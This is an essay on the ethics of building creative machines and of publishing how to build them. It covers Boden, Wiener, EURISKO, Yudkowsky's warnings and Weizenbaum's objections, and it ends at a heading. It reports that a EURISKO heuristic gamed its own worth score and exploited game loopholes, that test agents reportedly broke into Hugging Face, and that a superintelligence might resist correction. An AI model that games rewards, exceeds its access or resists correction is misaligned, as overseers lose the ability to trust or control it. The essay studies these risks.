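# Whether to build creative machines, or tell others how, once the method is known

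## What creative machines are, and what their makers can hold back

A creative machine produces new and valuable ideas or works that its maker did not foresee. It might prove a theorem, write a string quartet or design a drug. People who know how to build one, or think they do, have to decide whether to build it and whether to tell anyone else how. Similar questions arose before such machines existed. In 1947 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who helped found the study of automatic control, publicly refused to share work that could help in building guided missiles. By the end of 2026 several companies had creative machines by this definition, and the questions had become practical.

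Refusing to build a creative machine and withholding the method are separate decisions, though easily confused. Refusing to build means knowing how to make the machine and not making it. Withholding the method means not telling others how to make it, whether or not one has built it. An inventor may build a machine and keep the design secret, and a professor may publish a design that she would never build.

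### Boden's account of creativity

The definition adapts one by Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist who used computer programs to study the human mind. Her *Creativity in a Nutshell* defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. A random string of notes is new but not valuable. A calculator that multiplies two long numbers may give a useful answer that no one has seen before, but the answer doesn't surprise the calculator's builder, who knew exactly what sort of thing would come out. Surprise depends on the observer, and for the ethics of building, the observer who matters is the maker. The maker of a creative machine can't foresee all its outputs, and so can't judge the machine in advance by judging them.

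Boden's *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998) distinguishes ideas that are new to the mind that has them from ideas that are new in history. A program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s to form its own mathematical concepts shows the difference. According to the Ethics and Public Policy Center in Washington (EPPC, 2005), the program seemed to arrive at several well-known theorems, but Lenat admitted that it found no mathematics new to mankind. A machine's results can also be new in neither sense. In October 2025 OpenAI celebrated ten solutions by its model GPT-5 to problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had left open. According to Internazionale's *L’ipotesi di Riemann e le ia per la matematica* (2026), the model had found the solutions in existing publications.

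The stakes are higher when a machine produces ideas that are new in history, because a machine that only rediscovers what is already in libraries adds little to what people can do, for good or ill. Rediscovery is still useful evidence for the builder, since a program that reached a known theorem by its own route may reach unknown ones the same way.

Boden also distinguishes three ways new ideas arise, which New Art Examiner's *Creativity Art* summarises as combining, exploring and transforming. Combining puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a small solar system, or when the music program Emmy rearranged patterns from a composer's scores. Exploring means finding things nobody had noticed within what Boden calls a conceptual space, a body of ideas with its own rules, such as chess or tonal music. The painter Harold Cohen's program AARON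 did this when it drew people and plants that existed in no earlier picture, but EPPC points out that it could not paint a one-armed person or change its style unless Cohen altered the code. Transforming changes the rules of the space, which makes possible ideas that previously made no sense. The chemist August Kekulé did this in 1865 when he proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a closed ring, while his colleagues still thought in open chains.

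*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) argues that artificial intelligence can model all three kinds of creativity (combinational, exploratory and transformational), in some cases with impressive results. Builders are least able to predict the results of transformational creativity, because it changes the rules on which their expectations rest.

### Lovelace's objection and Minsky's answer

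The oldest argument that machines cannot be creative comes from Ada Lovelace, the English mathematician who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, the philosophers Dustin Stokes and Elliot Samuel Paul explain that, on Lovelace's view, a program can yield only what its memory already stores or its code already contains, so nobody gets more out than the programmer put in. Alan Turing replied in 1950 that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to the fallacy that machines cannot surprise us.

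Lovelace's sentence can be read as a claim about prediction (the programmer knows what will come out) or about credit (whatever comes out is the programmer's achievement). Turing's reply addresses only the first. The second is still disputed. Stokes and Paul hold that real creativity expresses agency, so novelty and value are not enough, while Boden regards whether computers could "really" be creative as a philosophical question with no clear answer. Someone deciding whether to build such a machine can leave the question open, because a machine that designs a new poison is equally dangerous whether or not we call it creative. But the credit claim is awkward for builders. If everything the machine does traces back to the programmer, then the programmer presumably bears the blame as well as the credit.

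In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disputed both the prediction claim and the idea that creativity is mysterious. He conceded that the earliest programs were lists of commands, and that programmers had to imagine every step. But the later General Problem Solver, by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, held rules of the form "if what you have differs from what you want in this way, try that method." The program applied a rule whenever it fitted, and the programmer did not have to know when that would be. With added advice about which situations lie nearer the goal, the search resembled a person climbing a hill in the dark by always stepping upward. It could get stuck on a minor peak, as Minsky remarked that people do too. Importantly, programmers could now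 write programs to solve problems that they could not solve themselves.

Minsky saw no substantial difference between ordinary and creative thought. He suspected that work looks creative mainly when the onlooker does not understand how the artist's mind produced it. In his view, anyone who can follow a conversation already has most of the mental equipment of a genius. He thought outstanding people differ in having a strong concern with some field, great skill in it and enough confidence to ignore their peers, and that a better way of learning underlies these traits. He imagined a child filling a pail with sand who happens to become interested in how the filling improves. A child who learns how to learn picks up further skills faster, including skills of learning, so a small early difference grows until it looks like a difference in kind. Minsky saw nothing in this process that a machine could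 not do, so creativity might appear in machines once engineers built ones that learn, and then learn to learn better.

Minsky offered this as the simplest hypothesis, without experimental evidence. Another of his speculations suggests a reason for caution. He speculated that genes for genius might evolve easily but that evolution might have weeded them out, because perhaps no culture could survive if each person found a wildly different and better way to think. He was writing about people, but the same worry could easily apply to machines.

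Minsky agreed with the sceptics that nobody can mechanise what nobody can explain, and differed from them only in expecting an explanation. That premise has not held up. Engineers have since built machines that make discoveries, though they had no theory of discovery to work from. Knowing how to train such a machine doesn't require knowing how it finds a proof. The method a builder might withhold is therefore more like a recipe than a theory of creativity, and others could follow it without knowing why it works.

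### The discoveries of 2026

In 2005 EPPC reported that no program had yet produced an important new theorem. There was a $100,000 prize for one, and the mathematician David Mumford, a judge for the prize, had said it would not be claimed: "Not now, not a hundred years from now." On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations certified it within a day. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The human share was smaller still in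 the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. An internal research model found a transformation that does not, and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and helped with the wording, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026). On 2 December the company posted the five-page result with Claude as its author. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean proof, which passed three separate checkers. In an extreme case of output that the maker did not foresee, OpenAI published a paper by its model on multiplying matrices without noticing that it contained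 a result about logic circuits that experts had sought for decades. Outside researchers found the result in the published paper, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026).

It is less clear which of Boden's kinds these discoveries belong to. In a March 2026 interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. These roughly correspond to Boden's transforming and combining. An earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker statement looks like combining. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) that it used many things people had toyed with but never put together. He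 thought the full proof had quite different ingredients, while his colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell whether it was a deep conceptual advance or a use of existing techniques. A system at Google provides a clearer example of exploring. It showed that eight smaller copies of any convex solid can always cover the original, using a new notion, the "shadow boundary", and about six pages of elementary geometry, according to Infobae's *Gemini 4 Carbon de Google resolvió un problema matemático de 70 años* (2026). So machines can clearly combine and explore. Mathematicians will know whether one has also transformed a field once they have read the long proofs.

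The timing surprised informed people. Understanding AI notes that Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and that practised forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that another problem on the same famous list would be solved by the end of 2026. A builder who plans to settle the ethics once the machine is close may get very little warning.

### What a builder can hold back

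Refusing to build is the most complete way to hold back. Nobody gets the machine or its discoveries, and the builder never learns for certain whether the method works.

A builder can also make the machine and keep it in-house. In August 2026, Anthropic described how Claude failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis but produced a different new result as an unintended by-product. The company published the mathematics but did not release the model. It did the same with four papers on the mathematics behind encryption, which came from unreleased versions of Claude, according to Ámbito's *Anthropic reveló que su IA encontró un nuevo método para resolver problemas*. Under this arrangement the public receives discoveries, but the company chooses the questions and can choose which answers to share. For example, when OpenAI announced a result in October on Yang-Mills theory, which is fundamental to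 particle physics, it left the files with a committee of five physicists and asked them to manage publication.

A maker can go further and let others use the machine. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Alpöge disproved a mathematical conjecture in July 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic offers to the public. Customers can make discoveries with it without knowing how to build another. Anthropic keeps some control, since it can refuse certain requests, watch for misuse or switch the service off.

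The builder loses that control once she publishes the method. Anyone with the means can then build a machine without her limits, and keep doing so after she has changed her mind. Teaching reaches fewer people, and the teacher can choose them, but those students go on to teach others. Teaching may also pass on more to each student, including practical skills that written instructions leave out.

These forms of holding back are hard to keep separate. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that Claude read a construction from an October OpenAI result nine days before finding its counterexample, and the finished paper acknowledges its influence. OpenAI had released only the mathematics, not a machine, but the mathematics helped a competitor's machine. Scientists are also pressing for more disclosure. Anthropic has not said which model it used on the Riemann hypothesis or what the work cost, according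 to Internazionale, while an independent advisory group set up by OpenAI wants every such announcement to state the model, the instructions, the time and the cost of computing.

### Who else knows

The effect of any of these choices depends on how many others know the method. Suppose a chemist works out how to build a machine that designs new molecules, including medicines and poisons.

If only one person knows how to build the machine, her refusal to build it or share the method delays it until somebody else has the same idea. In the meantime, patients go without the medicines it could invent, and nobody is exposed to the poisons. She makes this choice for people who have no say in it. Publishing the method would be just as serious a decision, because it would become available to everyone at once.

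If three firms also know the method, her refusal no longer prevents the machine from being built, though it may slow the work or leave it to less careful people. Publishing the method would still be a grave step, because it would raise the number of possible builders from four to many thousands.

If the method is already in textbooks, keeping it secret achieves nothing, and one more lecture on it changes little. A researcher can still ask whether she wants to build such a machine and what she would do with it. Those questions are about her own conduct and have little to do with how many harmful inventions exist.

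Mathematical discovery at the end of 2026 looks like the middle case, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run such machines and none of them fully explains how to make one. But a builder may not know which case she is in. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge worked for almost a year on problems related to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and made their breakthrough on 15 August 2026. Rumours then led them to contact OpenAI and, according to the programmer Simon Willison, they learned that a team there was working on a related problem with a similar approach. They were competing over a theorem, but a builder can misjudge her rivals over a method in the same way. A builder who wrongly believes she is alone protects nobody by staying silent, while one who wrongly believes that others are close behind may build a machine that no one else was about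 to make.

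## Refusing to build because the machine's inventions cannot be foreseen

A builder who is the only person who knows the method, or believes she is, has a reason to hesitate. A creative machine is worth building because it finds things its maker did not think of, and she has not checked those things. So the more creative the machine, the less she can vouch for it. A structural engineer can approve a bridge because she has calculated the loads on it, but the designer of a machine that invents bridges, medicines or trading strategies would be approving things that don't exist yet.

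Even if a maker can't foresee what a machine will invent, she can examine an invention before anybody uses it, and examining is often much easier than inventing. Nobody foresaw the steps of the Riemann proof, yet computers could check every one. A maker can also rule out whole classes of output without knowing their members. A chess programmer can promise that her program will never make an illegal move, even though she can't say which legal move it will make next. The case for refusing is therefore strongest in two situations that worried Norbert Wiener: when the machine acts before anyone has examined its ideas, and when nobody can write down which ideas would do harm.

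### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener, who had refused in 1947 to share work useful for missiles, discussed learning machines in a lecture to American scientists in December 1959. *Science* printed it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He began with the popular belief that machines have no originality and can produce only what people put into them. He wanted people to give up this belief entirely, because it falsely reassured them that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this may make them "both effective and dangerous".

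Wiener's evidence came from checkers. The simplest game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, adds them up for each possible move, and plays the move with the highest total. An opponent soon learns how it plays. A learning program also stops occasionally to review past games, works out which weights would have fitted the won games better than the lost ones, and continues with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, he reported, such programs played markedly better than the people who had written them, though they were still clumsy in the endgame. The programmer had chosen the factors but not the weights or the resulting tactics.

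Wiener thought the machine's speed made this dangerous. He granted that people may eventually understand any machine they can build, but this could possibly take years or generations, and the machine may finish its task first, which would make their criticism too late to matter. He compared the maker to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who gets no signals about the position of his limbs, and so falls over. A maker may likewise have a working off switch but not know when to use it. For example, a factory owner who programs his plant to produce as many bottles as possible may go bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

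The factory does exactly what its owner asked. Wiener saw the same literalness in *The Monkey's Paw*, a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He expected the same problem with military machines. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its designers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to stop had better be sure that the purpose put into it is the one people really want.

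He also drew a comparison with slavery. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and a clever Greek slave must often have managed his Roman master. Wiener asked scientists to drop the assumption that using new powers faster is always better, and to imagine as fully as they could where those powers might lead. He didn't tell his audience to stop building, so a builder who refuses outright goes further than his paper did.

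Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the odd malfunction, puts out only what has been put in. If it seems to have intentions, they are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer wrote. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise must either believe in magic or deny that people have wills. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the new field neither a myth nor a threat to man.

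Samuel's reply is a good answer to the comparison with slaves, if Wiener meant that machines would come to want things of their own. But it doesn't answer the example of the bottle factory, which has no will and whose ruinous output follows from the owner's intention by rules the owner approved. A programmer can write both the goal and the rules without working out their consequences. On Samuel's account, a builder who distrusts her machine distrusts her own instructions, perhaps with good reason.

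For a long time, events supported Samuel's view on the question of harm. His *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) comments on an earlier, more cheerful paper in which Wiener had thought computers too crude to be an independent danger. Looking back after two decades, Samuel called Wiener's later concern an almost paranoid obsession and his fears largely unjustified. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, reprinted from a project that collects past panics about technology, also says that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. In one draft of the 1981 piece, Samuel expected computers to enter many of the fields that Wiener had believed closed to them, and supposed that this would have made Wiener even more worried.

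Wiener was right about originality. Samuel's description fitted programs whose rules somebody had typed in. Engineers now train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers improve, and nobody writes the rules it ends up following. The delay in understanding is also real. OpenAI published its model's result on logic circuits before anyone at the company knew it was there. That delay hurt nobody, because a theorem in a paper has no effect until someone uses it, but Wiener was warning about machines that keep acting during the delay.

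### EURISKO

In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat of Stanford University built a program that changed its own rules of discovery. His mathematics program of the 1970s, AM, had started from 115 ideas about sets and reached arithmetic and the prime numbers. But after about 200 discoveries, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), the share of worthwhile ideas fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent, and AM began defining such things as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that the heuristics, or rules of thumb, he had given AM were suited to sets and no longer helped once it had moved on to numbers. To keep making discoveries, a program would have to discover new heuristics too.

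Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) how the new program did this. It stored everything it dealt with as a list of labelled slots. A weapon, a number and a heuristic each had a slot for its worth, on a scale from 0 to 1000, and another for whoever or whatever had created it. Because heuristics had the same form as everything else, one heuristic could examine, alter or combine others, and could even work on itself. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, gives an example. One heuristic was to look for more specialised versions of anything that is sometimes useful but sometimes just takes up a lot of time. The heuristic itself fitted that description, so EURISKO applied it to itself and produced several narrower rules. One useful rule called for extremely specialised versions of things that *usually* waste time.

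The program became famous through Traveller, a game of futuristic naval war. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships. Each ship involved about 50 choices, such as armour, fuel and weapons, so no computer could try every combination. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and let EURISKO stage battles between fleets of its own design. After each battle, the program looked for differences between winner and loser and proposed several general rules to explain the result. It then tested these rules against earlier battles. If more than one passed, it built new fleets that obeyed one rule and broke another, and made them fight. The worth assigned to energy guns, for instance, fell from 500 to 100 because ships could easily carry enough armour to stop them.

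After some 10,000 battles and 1,300 hours of computing, EURISKO had a fleet that experienced players laughed at. Most players brought about 20 nimble ships with one enormous gun each, close to what the game's designers had calculated to be best. EURISKO had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 50 ships and its opponent lost 19, which left the opponent with one. The fleet won the American championship in July 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, and in 1982 EURISKO won again with fast ships that had no armour. Johnson reports that the organisers told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he won a third time, and he withdrew.

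Lenat credited himself with about 60 percent of the win and the program with 40 percent, and said that neither could have won alone. The innovative designs came from EURISKO. Every morning he went through its results, deleting heuristics he judged wrong and rewarding those he liked. One morning, Lenat and colleagues write, he noticed that a beaten fleet had one survivor, a lifeboat that nothing could hit. EURISKO had not recognized how valuable this was, so he made sure that the tournament fleet included one. A 2013 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, includes the view that Lenat had probably won the game himself and used EURISKO for simulations too tedious to do by hand. Either way, a person reviewed the program's ideas before they reached anyone else, so its good record is limited evidence about machines that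 work unsupervised.

Lenat acknowledged that EURISKO had found loopholes, not principles of naval design. Under the rules, for example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number aboard to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and had no effect. Every such ship was legal. The game's designers, like someone writing a chess program, had fixed in advance what the machine could produce. EURISKO stayed within those limits, but the result still wasn't the game they had meant to create. Lenat thought that EURISKO did well partly because it lacked common sense, and so had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looks like. This is uncomfortable for a builder, because people also use common sense to recognize that a permitted move is a bad idea.

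The program's work on microchips went better. Engineers were learning to stack circuits in layers, and nobody yet had good rules for designing them. Systematic search produced few useful designs, but EURISKO, guided by heuristics including one that favoured symmetry, soon found a small device that performed two logical operations at once. The device was unconventional because two kinds of electric current had to cross inside a single thin film. James Gibbons, a co-author of the chip paper, made it in his laboratory in April 1982, and it worked. Another design, for a memory cell, had a drawback: it would work best on a Möbius strip. Nobody needed to foresee the inventions in this field, because an engineer could build one and measure it.

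Johnson describes a less reassuring run of EURISKO, in which a new heuristic's worth kept climbing. The heuristic was searching for the concepts with the highest worth and writing its own name into the slot that recorded their creator. Lenat had meant worth to measure usefulness, but the program had found a way to raise it without doing anything useful. He caught this because he was reading the results and the program was small enough to read. Wiener's speed argument applies when a maker isn't reading the results or can't keep up with them.

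EURISKO was far from escaping anyone's control. Lenat hoped it would improve the code that ran it, but he reported that its attempts always produced bugs. It also needed a person to enter new concepts for every field. According to LessWrong, this limit is why he moved on to Cyc, a vast database of common-sense facts. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem close, but observed that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

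### The dispute over rebuilding it

Lenat never released EURISKO's code. A programmer in Russia posted *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) on LessWrong, complaining that to his knowledge nobody had seriously tried to confirm Lenat's results. He suggested that the whole thing might be a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner's posture. He proposed that the forum's members write an open version.

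Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, objected. He had once described EURISKO as perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. He was glad the code was unpublished and thought that rebuilding it would not serve humanity, though he doubted that such fears had anything to do with Lenat's motives. He wanted people to work on what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI that is reliably safe for humans. He thought that an AI that rewrites itself can stay safe only if each change is exact, which requires an exact theory of intelligence. EURISKO instead kept whatever changes seemed to work. Yudkowsky thought this approach could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most intellectual work that people can do, but not to a safe one. He said explicitly that EURISKO had not got far enough to be a catastrophe. But he did not know how much further a program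 would have to go, and he thought that anything even slightly more impressive than earlier attempts had a noticeable chance of going fatally wrong, even if all the surprises before it had been pleasant.

This is a stronger version of the argument about vouching, because mistakes can accumulate. A maker who misjudges one invention can discard it, but if the invention is the next version of the inventor, the mistake passes into everything that version makes. A commenter called rwallace pointed out that this is awkward to test, because the main ability to test in a new version is its ability to write a still newer one, which would need testing in the same way, and so on. He concluded that self-improvement of this kind would not work. Another commenter replied that a program could set its successor other hard problems whose answers are easy to verify. That might show that the successor is clever,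 but not what it will do with problems whose answers nobody can verify.

Several people in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* thought the danger Yudkowsky warned of was remote. The programmer who proposed the project had since spent half an hour with Lenat's papers without working out the program's main loop, so rebuilding it would be a large creative job. Another commenter cited a 2005 paper in which leading researchers tested their algorithm on a simulated monkey in a five-by-five playroom. He did not expect such a program to take over the world soon.

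Others said that nobody would get a theory of safe AI without experiments. Programmers run large programs before finishing them, and people flew aeroplanes before they had much theory of flight. The comparison is fair if an accident kills only a few people and the rest of the field can learn from it, but Yudkowsky feared an accident that would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

One suggestion was to build a machine that did only mathematics. It would return a proof or a refutation and nothing else, and its operators would wipe its memory after each question. A critic answered that others could adapt the design to less restricted work. The proposer replied that this would be an argument against any AI research. The companies whose models now prove famous theorems instead built general models that also do mathematics, without the restriction that was supposed to make the machine safe to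 try.

The most direct challenge came from rwallace, who argued that fear of AI was itself the danger. Humanity lives on one planet with limited resources, he wrote, and will die out unless it develops better technology, which requires smarter software. If fear stops able people from building anything ambitious, humanity may lose its only chance. Another commenter broke this argument into six conditions that all had to hold, guessed a probability for each, and multiplied them to get about 1 in 50,000. The figure is only as reliable as the guesses, but the method is useful, and one could also apply it to Yudkowsky's fear, which depends on several things being true at once.

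### What the harmless revival shows

Lenat died in 2023, and the code surfaced that November. White_Flame describes the discovery in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. A remark about Lenat's thesis led White_Flame to search for the AM file names listed in it, and the search turned up Lenat's old Stanford directories in a public archive, where a password had protected them until his death. They held AM, EURISKO and files on Traveller. White_Flame posted the code on GitHub, and another user got EURISKO running "with almost no changes". Anyone can now run the program that Yudkowsky was glad to see unpublished, and no disaster has followed.

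The harmless revival of EURISKO is only weak evidence that Yudkowsky was wrong. If one person had put the chance of disaster at 1 percent and another at zero, the outcome would give almost no reason to prefer either estimate, because it was 99 percent likely on the first and certain on the second. It would be strong evidence against an estimate of 90 percent, but Yudkowsky had said that EURISKO itself was not far enough along to be dangerous, so he too would have expected a harmless revival. The revival was also a weak test of what he opposed. In 2009 the idea was for keen programmers to rebuild the system and play with it, at a time when it still looked like a possible way forward. By the end of 2023 it was a historical curiosity, and companies were selling far more capable systems.

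His broader claim, that each small advance carries a noticeable risk, has been tested better. If every step carried an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 100 steps unharmed would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. For 300 steps it would be about 5 percent. AI developers have taken many steps since 2009, so a constant risk of even 1 percent per step is hard to believe. A risk that grows with the machine's abilities is easier to believe and closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. In that case, the safety of early steps is little evidence that later ones will be safe. But if people expect every step to be safe until the final one, experience can't confirm their view in time to be useful, so they have to explain why the final step would go wrong.

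The record does count against Yudkowsky's sense of where to look. Hand-entered concepts and heuristics did not lead to general intelligence. One commenter in 2009 remarked that the next dangerous step might as easily be a neural network running on a supercomputer, which is much closer to what happened. A builder who gives up a promising project because it might be the fatal one can easily pick the wrong project. In this case the mistake did little harm, since the project led nowhere. Giving up a fruitful project would have been a much greater loss, and it is hard to tell in advance which kind a project is.

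### Minsky's worry about too many better ideas

So far the fear has been that the maker will fail to catch a bad invention. Minsky speculated that perhaps no culture could survive if everyone found a wildly different, better way to think. This concern would apply even if every invention were good, because a culture depends on people being able to follow, correct and teach one another's reasoning. If each person reasoned by a private method, nobody could check anyone else's reasoning, even if every method were excellent.

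The speculation did not put Minsky off building. In the same essay he looked forward to programs that would write better programs to replace themselves. But he also thought that producing originality was a less interesting problem than building controls to exploit and suppress it as appropriate. A builder who takes the speculation seriously would want to have those controls before building the machine.

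History gives some reason to doubt him. Societies have adopted algebra, statistics and double-entry bookkeeping, all of them better ways to think, and have survived. In each case the people who understood the method could teach it to others, and survival may depend on that. But a computer can certify a proof as long as the Riemann one well before any person has learned enough from it to teach it. On the other hand, today's machines don't obviously produce wild variety. A few companies' models answer questions for an enormous number of people, and the greater danger to a culture might be that everyone thinks alike.

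### The case since 2025

Yudkowsky restated his case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. The book is about superintelligence, a machine better than people at practically every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds such a machine with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die. They do not say that safe superintelligence is impossible in principle.

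In 2009 Yudkowsky had objected to a program that altered its own rules without a theory. In the book, he and Soares object that modern AI has no written rules to alter. They say engineers grow a model rather than craft it. Engineers understand the training procedure, but they can't tell from the resulting numbers what the model will aim at. Training rewards success, and more than one set of aims can produce success during training. Their main analogy is evolution, which selected human beings for passing on their genes and produced a species that likes sweet things and invented contraception. Nobody who knew only the selection rule would have predicted that. A superintelligence might likewise end up with aims that matched its makers' wishes in training but departed from them once it had new options. It would then pursue those aims through inventions that people would not foresee.

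Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept that their failure to describe the disaster in detail weakens their case. An amateur who plays a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that he will lose. They think the outcome is clear enough and only the route to it is hidden, whereas in the original argument the maker's inability to foresee the machine's ideas was a reason for doubt about the outcome. They also think people would get no second attempt, because a machine able to defeat its makers would not let them correct it. They therefore want governments to halt this kind of development everywhere by treaty.

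The philosopher William MacAskill, reviewing the book, found the comparison with evolution weak. Evolution had no foresight and never inspected its products, whereas developers can test a model in many situations, including ones designed to make it fail, and adjust the training if they dislike the results. He also argued that imperfect aims need not lead a machine to kill everyone. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the book relies on a sudden leap from machines people can control to machines they can't, and gives too little reason to expect one.

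If abilities grow gradually rather than in such a leap, makers will see how things go wrong in weaker machines while the damage is still small, as happened with the EURISKO heuristic that took credit for other rules' discoveries. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR described the following month. Someone who expects gradual growth can treat such an event as a lesson and reasonably build in small steps, provided she is ready to stop when the surprises get worse. That plan isn't open to someone who expects a leap, because the last safe machine would look much like the ones before it.

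## Refusing to build for the sake of human creative work

Some people would want a builder to leave a creative machine unbuilt even if she could prove that it would never do harm. They think that certain work belongs to people, or that it loses its worth once a machine can supply any amount of it. For them, a machine that writes good string quartets all day is a problem because it works well, so better testing wouldn't help.

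### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known early case for such refusal in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) describes the book's subject as the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. Weizenbaum accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible, but he distinguished deciding, a computation that can eventually be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgment and draws on things like emotion. According to SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wanted to keep important decisions away from computers because they would always lack compassion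 and wisdom.

John McCarthy of Stanford, who had given artificial intelligence its name, drafted a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book, and the two men argued over the draft in April 1976. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) complained that McCarthy had misread most of the book, but confirmed one of the main points McCarthy found in it, that there are tasks programmers should not give to computers. He thought a computer's intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs because it would learn about the world through experiences very unlike a person's. He was not arguing that computers would fail at these tasks, and had written that he saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer could reach.

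McCarthy and Weizenbaum tested the principle on psychotherapy. McCarthy had observed that if nobody should do a task, computers shouldn't do it either. Both men agreed that people sometimes should practise psychotherapy, so McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a machine that did it and cured patients. Weizenbaum answered that cutting into the front of the brain also "cures" certain mental disorders, but harms both the patient and the surgeon. Many surgeons, he wrote, spend years seeing patients as objects to cut and sew, and end up seeing everyone that way, including themselves. A surgeon needs some of this distance to operate. But no one should lead a patient to regard himself as a mere object, and Weizenbaum feared that a machine therapist would necessarily do so. He believed the resulting picture of what it means to be human would do far too much harm to human culture.

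In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) preferred to say that brain surgery of this kind doesn't cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. The wording matters because if "cure" covers everything important about the patient, the damage Weizenbaum feared would count as a failed treatment, which doctors know how to look for. McCarthy asked whether it would be immoral to try to write a psychiatric program if its makers took the precautions customary in medicine, though he had no such program to recommend and thought the work premature. He also doubted that different experience must produce an alien mind, since people who are both deaf and blind may come to views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's.

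McCarthy's other complaint was practical. Weizenbaum had called some research obscene, including work towards a computer therapist, and McCarthy asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not being guilty of obscenity. He worried that the charge would help people who wanted the power to approve or forbid scientific work.

A medical trial would answer only part of Weizenbaum's objection. It could show whether patients felt or functioned worse, but it wouldn't measure the harm he also feared to people who never use a machine therapist and merely live in a society that has them. But he gave no way to tell whether that harm had occurred, and he presented it as a belief with which one may disagree. It is also unclear how far the argument applies beyond therapy, because much of what a patient comes for is somebody's care, and a concert listener isn't in anyone's care. To extend the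 objection to composing, someone would have to show that machine-made music leads people to think less of human beings, and at least one distinguished listener reported something close to that.

### David Cope's Emmy

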